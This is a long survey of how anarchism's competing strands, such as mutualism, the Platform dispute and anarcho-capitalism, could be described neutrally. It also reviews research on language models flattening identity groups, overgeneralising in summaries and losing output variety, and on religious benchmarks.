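Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, a French printer who took the name "anarchist" in 1840, attacked the property of landlords and lenders, who draw an income from things that other people use. Mutualism is the strand of anarchism that descends from him. In a mutualist society without a state, bakers would own their oven because they work at it. They would price their bread roughly by the labour they put into it, and a mutual bank would lend them money at little or no interest.

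Collectivists, above all the Russian revolutionary Mikhail Bakunin and his followers, wanted workers to own ovens, land and factories in common but be paid according to their work. Anarchist communists objected to tying pay to work. Peter Kropotkin argued in *The Conquest of Bread* (1892) that everyone has a right to well-being from wealth that society produced together, so whoever needs bread should take it. He also argued that nobody can measure exactly what one person's labour is worth, so a collectivist bakery would have no basis for setting wages.

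Syndicalists are less concerned with how goods are distributed than with who takes over production. They want unions to fight employers now and run production after the revolution. Many anarchist communists worked in unions but doubted that unions were enough. In *A Project of Anarchist Organisation*, the Italian anarchist communist Errico Malatesta (1927) warned that movements built on immediate material interests tend to grow conservative as their members' conditions improve. He therefore wanted separate anarchist organisations both inside and outside the unions.

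"Individualist anarchist" is the least informative of these labels because it covers both Benjamin Tucker and Max Stirner. Tucker, an American editor, favoured private possession and free competition, and would have let a baker hire an assistant in a truly competitive market. Stirner, a German philosopher, recognised no duty to the state and no duty to respect anyone else's property. In *The Anarchist Landscape*, the philosopher Roderick Long shows that the market individualists and Stirner's admirers overlapped little. Most of the nineteenth-century market individualists wrote before Stirner, ignored him or rejected him, while some of his later admirers were communists.

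The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017, revised December 2025) also covers feminist, Black, Indigenous, green and Christian anarchism. These start from a particular kind of domination or a religious commitment, and a person can combine most of them with an economic strand.

Anarchists disagree about violence even within a strand. Malatesta, an anarchist communist, thought that only proportionate violence could overthrow a regime that relied on violence, yet he also said that a horror of violence set anarchists apart from everyone else. Emma Goldman, also an anarchist communist, defended revolutionary violence early in her career and later had doubts. Leo Tolstoy, a Christian anarchist, rejected force altogether. Gandhi, speaking in 1916 of India's bomb-throwing anarchists, called himself an anarchist "of another type". An assistant can attribute these positions to the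 people who held them, but it can't infer someone's view of violence from their view of property.

### The Platform and the synthesis

In June 1926 the Group of Russian Anarchists Abroad, exiles from the former Russian Empire living in Paris, proposed a common programme for anarchists. In their *Organizational Platform of the General Union of Anarchists (Draft)*, as it is titled in the 2006 English translation, they blamed the movement's weakness on "chronic general disorganization". They had seen the Bolsheviks defeat the anarchists in the Russian Revolution, and many anarchists join them. They wanted a General Union of Anarchists committed to class struggle, violent revolution and common ownership.

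Five people signed the Platform's *Organisational Section* (1926), including Nestor Makhno, who had led a peasant army in Ukraine. It set out four principles. The first two were that members would share one theory and one set of tactics. The third was "collective responsibility", under which the Union would answer for what each member did, and each member for what the Union did. The fourth was federalism, which it defined as a free agreement that obliges those who enter it to carry out common decisions. An executive committee would guide the member groups' theory and organisation.

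The Platform's signatories expected individualists to attack them "foaming at the mouth", but many of their critics were not individualists. Luigi Fabbri, an Italian anarchist communist, warned in *About a Project for Anarchist Organization* that the Platform would tend to exclude others besides the individualists and the opponents of organisation. Malatesta agreed that anarchists needed to organise, but he called the proposed Union "a government and a church". He argued that if the Union had to answer for every member's actions, it would have to supervise them all.

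Malatesta also doubted that the Union's decisions would reflect what its members wanted. A majority in each group would choose the delegates, who would then decide by majority vote, so a minority of members could prevail. Suppose five groups have five members each. In each of three groups, three members support a proposal and two oppose it, while everyone in the other two groups opposes it. The delegates pass it by three votes to two, although only nine of the 25 members are in favour.

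The Russian anarchist Voline offered a different remedy, which he and others called synthesis. Voline (1925), in *Synthesis (Anarchist)*, had already argued for bringing the currents together without letting the anarchist idea become rigid. In their reply to the Platform, Voline (1927) and his co-writers held that every anarchist school contained something valid. They saw class struggle as anarchism's means, humanitarian ethics as its foundation and individual freedom as its goal. They wanted a journal open to all tendencies, where anarchists could work towards a common position by debating specific problems.

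Sébastien Faure (1927) compared anarchism to a chemical compound of syndicalism, communism and individualism. He gave it the formula S₂C₂I₂ but allowed the proportions to vary by region, such as S₃C₂I₁ in one and S₁C₂I₃ in another. He also admitted that the three currents in France had been waging "open, bloody, implacable warfare" on one another, and he blamed this fighting for the movement's weakness.

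The Platform dismissed such a union as a mechanical collection of people who would split at the first test. That was a little unfair to Voline, who cited a 1919 resolution by a Ukrainian anarchist congress that also rejected a "mechanical alliance" and called for agreement on basic positions. In the *Exchange Between Malatesta and Makhno on the Platform* (1930), Makhno suggested that Malatesta might have misunderstood the project. In 2006, the Platform's English translator wrote that the question of organisation still provoked ferocious debates.

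This dispute makes it harder to summarise anarchism neutrally. An assistant that presents one programme as the anarchist position does what the Platform called for and most of its critics opposed. If it says that each strand contributes part of a larger truth, it sounds even-handed but adopts the view of Voline and Faure. It can avoid both by saying what each strand holds and reporting that anarchists disagree about whether the strands belong together.

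### Whether anarcho-capitalists are anarchists

Anarcho-capitalists want to abolish the state and leave everything it does, including policing and the courts, to private property and the market. The American economist Murray Rothbard was their most influential writer, but he didn't always call himself an anarchist. Mises Daily's *Are Libertarians "Anarchists"?* reproduces an essay he wrote in the mid-1950s and never published. In it he concluded that libertarians like himself were not anarchists, because every group that had used the name held some socialist economic doctrine, and he proposed "nonarchist" instead.

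By the 1970s Rothbard had changed his mind. He defined an anarchist society as one that gives nobody a legal way to commit aggression against another person or their property. This definition excludes states, because they tax people without their consent and forbid competitors to offer protection, but it allows capitalism, which Rothbard understood as free exchange between owners. He told an interviewer in 1972 that anarchism and capitalism were each the fullest expression of the other. He also claimed Tucker and Lysander Spooner, another American individualist, as intellectual predecessors, while rejecting their economics.

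David Friedman reached a similar position in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), but argued mainly from consequences. He defined government as an agency of legitimised coercion, meaning that people accept acts from it that they would consider rights violations if anyone else committed them. In his alternative, households buy protection from competing firms. If a customer of one firm accuses a customer of another of stealing a television, the firms could fight, but fighting is expensive, so they would do better to agree on an arbitrator in advance. By his definition of government, Friedman is an anarchist because no agency in the society he proposes has special rights.

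*An Anarchist FAQ*, a long reference work that anarchist activists have kept online since the 1990s, argues against counting "anarcho"-capitalists as anarchists. Anarchist Writers' *Are "anarcho"-capitalists really anarchists?* argues that opposing government is necessary but not sufficient for being an anarchist, because anarchists must also oppose exploitation and capitalist property. It quotes Rothbard, who condemned the state for claiming ultimate decision-making power over a territory, yet gave landowners the same power over their land, including land where other people live and work.

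Rothbard imagined a king who, facing a libertarian revolt, dissolves his government but first divides the whole country among himself and his relatives as private property. His subjects now pay rent instead of tax and obey the same people. Rothbard thought the rebels should reject the trick because the king had not acquired the land justly. The FAQ replies that the tenants would be no freer if the king's title were just. It argues that Rothbard objects only to who holds the power, not to the power itself as an anarchist would.

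Anarcho-capitalists can answer that a tenant has agreed to the landlord's terms and can leave. Their critics point out that people can also leave a country, which no anarcho-capitalist accepts as a defence of the state. The two sides therefore disagree about whether authority based on property and a contract can still be domination, and a dictionary definition can't resolve that disagreement.

In its other main argument, Anarchist Writers' *Is "anarcho"-capitalism a type of anarchism?* concedes that most academics treat anarcho-capitalism as a kind of anarchism but considers this irrelevant: "What counts is what anarchists think anarchism is." The great majority of anarchists do seem to reject anarcho-capitalism, though the FAQ cites no count. But the argument is circular as a test of membership, because someone has to decide who the anarchists are before asking them. Rothbard could use the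 same argument to exclude left-wing anarchists. In the 1950s essay he wrote that left-wing anarchism "is not really anarchism at all", because he thought abolishing private property would require something like a state.

Long tests the proposed criteria on individualists whom social anarchists (communists, collectivists and syndicalists) accept as anarchists. Excluding supporters of private security firms would rule out anarcho-capitalists, but also Tucker and Spooner. Excluding supporters of wage labour would rule out Tucker, and excluding supporters of rent would rule out Spooner. Requiring opposition to the wage system, however, would let in Friedman, who opposed it when he wrote his book's second edition. Long, who is sympathetic to left-wing market anarchism, prefers to sort people by family resemblance into social anarchists, left-wing market anarchists and anarcho-capitalists. Left-wing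 market anarchists have more in common with each of the other two groups than those groups have with each other.

This explains why the boundary looks different from different places but doesn't settle where to draw it. The middle group doesn't agree on that either. The Center for a Stateless Society, which Long associates with left-wing market anarchism, published *The Age-Old Question* (Fleischmann, 2022), which classed anarcho-capitalism as radical libertarianism and said that anarchists "of all stripes" rejected its claim to be anarchist.

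Reference works handle the dispute differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists anarcho-capitalism among the individualist forms of anarchism. It also cites Rothbard's "nonarchist" essay under the year 2008, thirteen years after his death, so a reader could easily mistake an early view for his final one. Paul Nursey-Bray's bibliography of anarchist thinkers, which the FAQ quotes, puts Rothbard under "On the Margins of Anarchist Theory" and warns that either including or omitting him would be contentious. This treatment is more useful to a newcomer because it shows that a dispute exists.

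A writer who begins a sentence with "Anarchists believe" can hardly avoid taking a side. "Anarchists oppose capitalism" excludes anarcho-capitalists. "Anarchists oppose the state", offered as a full definition, includes them but omits what most other strands consider essential. Even if it is offered only as a minimum, anarchists disagree about what opposing the state involves. Some philosophical anarchists deny that states have legitimate authority but see no duty to abolish them. Long adds that workers' federations, self-governing towns and private security firms each look to some anarchists like a state in disguise.

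Attributing views to the people who hold them helps, but a single word can still imply that one side is right. The word "other" in "Most other anarchists reject anarcho-capitalism" counts anarcho-capitalists as anarchists. An assistant could write instead that anarcho-capitalists call themselves anarchists and that social anarchists generally deny that they are. Both sides could accept that as a report of the dispute.

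### Shared concepts instead of a creed

In *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996), the political theorist Michael Freeden developed a method for describing an ideology as an arrangement of concepts rather than a list of doctrines. An ideology would be unrecognisable without its core concepts, as liberalism would be without liberty. Adjacent concepts give the core a more definite meaning. Peripheral concepts are either less important or tied to the policies of a particular time and place. Liberty, equality and justice are essentially contested concepts in Gallie's sense, so people who use an ideology have to settle on one meaning for each and treat it as obvious. Freeden called this decontestation.

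The philosopher Benjamin Franks applied Freeden's method to social anarchism. He placed four things at its core: rejection of the state, rejection of capitalism, the view that relations with others form the self, and the principle that anarchists' methods must embody their goals. In 2018 Franks, Nathan Jun and Leonard Williams edited *Anarchism: A Conceptual Approach*, whose contributors examine anarchist concepts one by one and sort them into Freeden's three groups.

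Both sides in the quarrel over the Platform endorsed organisation, responsibility and federalism, so a list of principles would make them look almost identical. They differed over what the words meant. The Platform took federalism to oblige members to carry out common decisions. Malatesta thought a congress could only make recommendations, which bound those who accepted them for as long as they accepted them. An assistant can report that both sides valued federalism and then explain the two meanings, which shows their common ground without inventing an agreed rule.

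Freeden's method is less helpful for deciding who counts as an anarchist, because it doesn't determine which texts to start from. Franks made rejection of capitalism part of the core, so anarcho-capitalists can't qualify as social anarchists on his account. A researcher who started with everyone who calls themselves an anarchist would find a thinner core, perhaps distrust of the state and a preference for voluntary cooperation. The method does make the question more precise, though, because researchers using it examine what happens when two concepts conflict. The FAQ claims that anarcho-capitalists give up elements of anarchism whenever these clash with capitalism. If that is right, property is the core of their ideology, and they resemble free-market libertarians more than Kropotkin.

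Using this approach, an assistant might answer that people who call themselves anarchists distrust state authority and value freedom and voluntary cooperation, but disagree about what freedom requires. Anarchist communists think it requires common ownership, Tucker thought it required free competition and an end to monopolies, and anarcho-capitalists think it requires full private property. Nobody could use this answer to decide what an anarchist must believe about property, so it isn't a creed. It also leaves out how many people hold each view, which can't be learned by analyzing concepts.

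### What can stand in for a survey

The usual evidence of what anarchists believed over-represents those who wrote. Books and pamphlets show what their authors thought, in their own terms, but most anarchists wrote neither. The philosopher Chiara Bottici, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that most anarchists were not interested in classifying themselves or building a canon. Sorting them into strands may therefore impose an order that matters more to readers than it did to them.

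Anarchist congresses voted on their resolutions, but Malatesta warned that they were even less representative than parliaments, since only people who had the money and whom the police hadn't stopped could attend. Many spoke only for themselves or a few friends, and delegates' mandates couldn't be checked properly because of the need to guard against spies. He still thought congresses were useful for setting out the opinions current among anarchists and drawing up "some kind of statistics from them". An assistant can treat a resolution as evidence of what the people at the congress thought.

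Statements by anarchist organisations don't cover anarchists who belong to none, some of whom avoid organisations deliberately. Malatesta divided anarchists into advocates and opponents of organisation, and teased the opponents for refusing to have a secretary while putting a comrade in charge of correspondence. The opponents issue few joint statements, so their views are easy to underestimate.

Scholars can compare texts that activists would rather keep apart, but they also have to choose what to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article mainly covers anarchism as a theory, not as activism, and its author says so. The article also describes Proudhon as defending "a kind of 'communism'", whereas the FAQ's writers call his mutualism anti-communist. Proudhon attacked communism in the book that the encyclopedia quotes, so an assistant that relied on this one article would blur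 the difference between two of the main strands of anarchism.

Wide copying can also make a source look more representative than it is, as it did with the American witches' thirteen principles. Debian, a free operating system, distributes *An Anarchist FAQ* as a software package, and many websites host copies. The FAQ is still a good source for what its writers and many other social anarchists think about capitalism.

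Even a perfect survey of anarchists would not fully settle what anarchism is. In *Majorities and Minorities*, reprinted in a 1965 collection of his work, Malatesta argued that having a majority doesn't prove anyone right, and he denied that majorities could define anarchism. An assistant can still report what most anarchists think, but it shouldn't present that as what anarchism holds.

Models can also get the basic facts of a dispute wrong. LLMpedia's *Organizational Platform of the General Union of Anarchists (Draft)*, an encyclopedia article that a language model wrote from memory, credits the Platform to Makhno, Peter Arshinov, Maria Goldsmith and Grigorii Maksimov. Makhno and Arshinov did sign it, with Ida Mett, Valevsky and Linsky, but Goldsmith and Maksimov criticised it. *Constructive anarchism* (1988) reprints Maksimov's critique under the spelling Maximov. The article hides this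 disagreement by listing two of the Platform's opponents as its authors, though one article can't show how often models make such mistakes.

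## Experiments on how language models portray groups

Researchers have asked language models to speak as members of a group, write stories about its members and summarise scientific research. None of the main experiments covers Pagans or anarchists, and few involve religion, but they help explain why a model might describe a varied group as if its members agreed.

### Models speaking as members of a group

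In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models can stand in for people in surveys and user studies. They ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B in July and August 2023, though *Nature Machine Intelligence* didn't publish the work until 2025.

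The researchers told each model to answer as an American with one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a Baby Boomer or a person with impaired vision. The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, but not religion or politics. Some questions asked what life was like for such a person, and others asked for political opinions or a judgment on whether a message was offensive. The researchers collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question, as well as answers from 3,200 people. Some of these people answered as themselves, and others imitated a member of a group they didn't belong to.

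The researchers counted a model as misportraying a group if its answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. Of their six measures of resemblance, two compared words and word pairs, two compared meaning, and two compared where the answers fell on a five-point scale. They compared meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

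For the question about what life was like, each identity had 24 comparisons, one for each combination of six measures and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the same was true in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 26 for women and 32 for non-binary people. Judgments of offensive messages showed no such effect. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border, which is what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would say.

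The researchers measured flattening by how much the 100 answers differed from one another in wording, meaning and position on the five-point scale. All four models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points. When the models answered as non-binary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. The human participants had more to say. One, who used both "he" and "they", called the matter complicated.

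The researchers tried two remedies. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but names helped less for White identities. Names would also be little use for Heathens or anarchists, whose names seldom reveal their beliefs. The other remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. GPT-4's wording became as varied as people's only at a temperature of 1.4, when some of the text was nonsense. Even then, its answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

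### Stories about births, weddings and deaths in India

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 500-word stories about birth, wedding and death rituals in four Indian states. In half the prompts, they asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. They used three versions of each prompt. In the first they asked only for a story, and in the second and third they included the earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. They generated 100 stories for each combination, or 7,200 in total.

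The researchers identified religions from details such as gods, rituals and places of worship, looked up castes in government lists, and compared the results with India's 2011 census. When the prompt only asked for a story, General Category castes were heavily over-represented in every state. Their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and 34 in Odisha. For death stories, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were significantly over-represented in all four states and all three rituals, while Muslims, about 14% of India's population, were nearly absent.

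Asking the model for more variety had uneven effects on caste representation. In Rajasthan's birth stories, asking for "a different story" brought the caste groups close to their real shares, while asking for "another story" made General Category castes too rare. In Uttar Pradesh's birth stories, these castes could still exceed their real share by 43 percentage points. The mix of religions hardly changed in three of the states. In Odisha, the model wrote more stories about tribal communities but tended to call them "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the most invented caste names, which appeared in 18.2% of stories.

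These prompts were a mild test, since "another story" could mean just another plot. The researchers acknowledge that a direct request for a Muslim wedding can produce one, but they were concerned with what GPT-4 Turbo wrote when the prompt didn't specify a religion.

Seth and colleagues suggest that the model is "winner-take-all", turning a group's modest lead in the training text into near-total dominance in the output. If 80% of the wedding stories in the training text were Hindu, a model that reproduced this proportion would write about 20 non-Hindu stories in every 100, but a model that always wrote the most likely kind would write none. The researchers argue that a scarcity of text can't explain the near-absence of Indian Muslims from the output, because a lot of digitised text by and about them exists. This is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the training data, so they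 couldn't measure how far the model had exaggerated a lead.

The wedding stories also contained far more marriages between caste groups than actually occur. The rates were close to what would happen if the model picked the bride's and groom's groups independently. If the groups' shares are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected rate is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃).

If a model chose each spouse's group independently, using invented shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, about 65% of marriages would be between groups, although such marriages remain taboo in many Indian families. A model could therefore give every group its correct share and still misrepresent how its members live. Similarly, five accurate percentages about Pagans can combine into a description that fits no actual Pagan.

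### Qualifications lost in summaries

A model can also make a group look uniform by dropping the words that limit a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes: quantified claims turned into generic statements, past-tense results put in the present tense, and findings turned into recommendations.

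When summarising research, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For example, one study reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. On full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in those by human experts. The most frequent change was from a quantified claim to a generic one.

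Summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how broadly they generalised. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with that instruction. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%, so raising it to get more varied answers may also produce more overgeneralised ones.

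Peters and Chin-Yee tested science summaries, so applying their finding to descriptions of religions or political movements is an inference. The change they found would turn Pew's figure for belief in reincarnation into "Hindus believe in reincarnation". But a model answering a question about Hindus usually isn't summarizing a single text, and its sources may already contain the generalization.

### Why a model may state only one view

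The first likely cause is uneven written sources, which favour well-documented strands in models as they do on Wikipedia. Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which gives an advantage to whatever the text mentions most often. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined items that a model produced for at least half of the 110 cultures tested. It proposed that these items, apparently including the T-shirt, occur far more often in the training text than their alternatives.

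A second possible cause is that outsiders' descriptions of a group outnumber its members' own. Wang and colleagues point out that online text rarely identifies its author's race or gender, while phrases such as "the Asian person" often come from someone writing about the group. They suggest that this explains their results for White people, who seldom mention being White, and for non-binary people, whom others often discuss. They didn't count the texts, so this remains a hypothesis, and it probably doesn't apply equally to every tradition. Anarchists wrote much of the literature on anarchism, so the bigger problem there may be that those writers don't represent other anarchists.

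The third cause concerns how strongly a model favours the likeliest answer. Wang and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the penalty that developers use in training, for rewarding likely text over varied text. That is at best half right. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 70% of texts continue one way and 30% another, a model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of

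−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

A model that predicts 99% and 1% has an average penalty of about 1.39. Cross-entropy therefore rewards a model for learning the right proportions.

The proportions can still be lost in decoding, the step that turns probabilities into words. If a system always picks the most likely word, it will pick a word with a 70% probability every time. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 preserves the proportions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the Indian stories at that setting, so its probabilities must already have been lopsided.

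Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same problem in a simpler task. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 trials. The temperature setting divides the gap between the options' scores. In some of their tests the gap was 14. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 14/0.85 ≈ 16.5, but the maximum setting was 2.

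The fourth cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it to produce answers that people or other models prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the loss of variety to "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. A rater who finds "Hindus believe in reincarnation" more natural than a sentence with percentages would push a model towards generic statements.

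In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

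| Stage | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Preference training reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, which had already lost most of its variety. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues consider this narrow source a likely reason for the early loss. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept about 93% of their variety. On prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety, which was more than its average loss. Both models still varied their wording but repeated the same content, so a user who asks an assistant to try again may get the same view in new words.

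Consulting a different company's assistant may not help much either. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests from real users. Each model answered 100 requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a measure where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

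In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time test with 15 more recent models and found that 80.5% of answers mentioned a river. They accept that answers cluster, but dispute how strongly the similarity scores support this. Answers to the same request share a topic and style, so 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people often compare time to a river too. Rewording the prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of ideas.

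The same doubt applies to religion. If five assistants all begin with reincarnation when asked about Hindus, they may be drawing on the same sources, or they may be repeating what most people would mention first. Either way, their agreement is weak evidence of what Hindus believe.

### Tests on newer models

Several of these findings come from old models. Wang and colleagues used systems from 2023, Seth and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, and Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated any of the three experiments in full on the leading models of late 2026. Penn State describes the nearest parallel to the first experiment, a comparison of more than 1,500 AI personas with real people. It also found stereotyped language and flattened identities, but in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, which are also out of date.

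Narrower tests show that simulated people still vary too little. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead (2026) gave personas to models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The personas reproduced the human spread of personality traits on questionnaires. But on two tests of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, every Claude Sonnet 4.6 persona got full marks, even those described as unreflective, while fewer than 10% of people did. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of errors. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes.

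Giving personas more detail doesn't reliably preserve the differences among a group's members. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions made the personas more alike and failed to preserve disagreement within subgroups. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in all eight models it tested, and two methods of training models to play personas made the loss worse.

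Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used four open models to simulate survey respondents from several countries. When the prompt gave only a country, the differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. With detailed personas, they shrank to between 14% and 59% of their real size, though the researchers had assigned the personas' traits without regard to country, which may explain part of the shrinkage. A model describing Pagans could likewise make Heathens too similar to one another and too different from Wiccans.

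### Playing a member and describing a group

Most of these experiments asked models to play a member of a group, but a user who asks what Pagans believe wants a description. Simulated Pagans should disagree with one another, but an assistant could correctly give every user the same description if it covered those disagreements. Some role-play instructions also ask for a "typical" member, and a model that gives the majority view every time has arguably followed them.

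Models are also much better at describing a group's opinions than at answering as its members. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with American survey results on 100 questions. When it played individual respondents, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the survey. When it estimated the percentages directly, the figure was 22%.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on economic questions about the American public and six groups within it, including Protestants. The assistant version of Olmo's 32B model had an error of about 43% when playing respondents and 19% when estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on estimates, had an error of 14%, compared with 27% for giving every option an equal share. Base models were better than their assistant versions at playing respondents, which supports the view that later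 training narrows the range of answers.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, simulate a real citizens' panel that had recommended resuming a construction project. In all six simulations, most of the simulated citizens ended up wanting to halt it. Yet every model correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly. The models may have learned the recommendation from their training text, but an assistant would learn the results of a published survey of Hindus the same way.

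This objection seriously limits what the role-play experiments show about descriptions, but it doesn't remove the concern. Few users ask for percentages, and a model that can report a disagreement when asked may not mention it otherwise. In *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India found that six models often misrepresented local cultures in stories, though the same models answered questions about the relevant cultural facts with surprisingly high accuracy. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict groups' answers to the World Values Survey, both as a single choice and as percentages. On 37% of the questions, a model's single choice differed from the option it gave the highest percentage.

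*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of research on simulated participants, summarises a comparison of models' answers to open-ended prompts with answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The models' answers were more alike than the people's, and their descriptions of social groups were especially uniform and positive on sensitive topics.

A model's percentages can also look accurate when it has little information about the group. Liu and colleagues found that one model's estimates matched opinion in Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, so fairly even guesses scored well. No representative survey of Pagans exists, so nobody could check whether a plausible set of percentages reflected information about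 them or a similar guess.

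## Religious benchmarks and the traditions that disagree within themselves

A benchmark usually needs an answer key, which is hard to write when a religion's members disagree about the answers. Some builders of religious benchmarks have left out questions that depend on doctrine. Others have scored only the beliefs that a religion's branches share, or have tested each branch's beliefs separately.

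### Counting mentions of religion

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) includes researchers from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. In May 2026 it released AllFaith, a benchmark of 150 questions about everyday life, such as how to save a marriage after an affair. Most came from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and consortium members contributed the rest. The questions don't mention religion, and *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 models would bring it up.

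Another model scored each answer 1 if it referred to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and 0 if it didn't. The average score was 0.084, so only about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. For comparison, 1,125 US adults rated questions from a larger pool of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. Their ratings averaged about 3 ("maybe") on a five-point scale and correlated only weakly with the models' behaviour (0.257).

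The researchers then kept the 150 questions with the widest gap between people and models, so both the gap and the low average partly reflect this selection. They had also asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", and people may expect something different from software. The paper's results section lists grief and happiness among the themes where models mention religion most, but its discussion lists them among the themes where models mention it least.

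The main finding is still plausible, because *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) found the same reticence in a test of advice to Muslims. When a dilemma had no obvious link to Islam and the user didn't mention their faith, seven general-purpose models cited the Qur'an or hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) in at most 4% of first answers. When the researchers told the models that the user was a practising Muslim, the share rose to between 64% and 98%.

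AllFaith gives full marks for any mention of religion, so it doesn't test how well a model describes a religion. If a user asks how to comfort a friend whose child has died, an assistant would get full marks for suggesting a pastor, for claiming that all Hindus take comfort in reincarnation, or for remarking that religions have many perspectives on grief. The second answer invents a consensus and the third is a blanket disclaimer, yet an answer that explained how two Hindu schools understand death would score no higher.

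Wingate and colleagues deliberately set the bar this low to avoid judging theology. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, Wingate said that a later phase would probably assess quality, such as whether an assistant that knows a user is Jewish and offers a Jewish answer gives a good one. He called this "much trickier", because people within a faith disagree and have different histories and priorities. He hoped that models would represent each group as it would want to be seen, while acknowledging controversies. This form of insider recognition gives less guidance when members want to be seen in incompatible ways, as folkish and inclusive Heathens do.

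### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues, who belong to the same consortium, tested for fairness without an answer key. They told each model that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, then swapped the two religions. The 14 religious identities gave 14 × 13 = 182 requests, and 20 models produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). A model could be cautious or supportive about conversion, as long as it was consistent across religions.

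None of the models was neutral. On average they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs over Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower. The researchers don't call every asymmetry a bias, because religions differ in how much they ask of members and how readily they accept converts.

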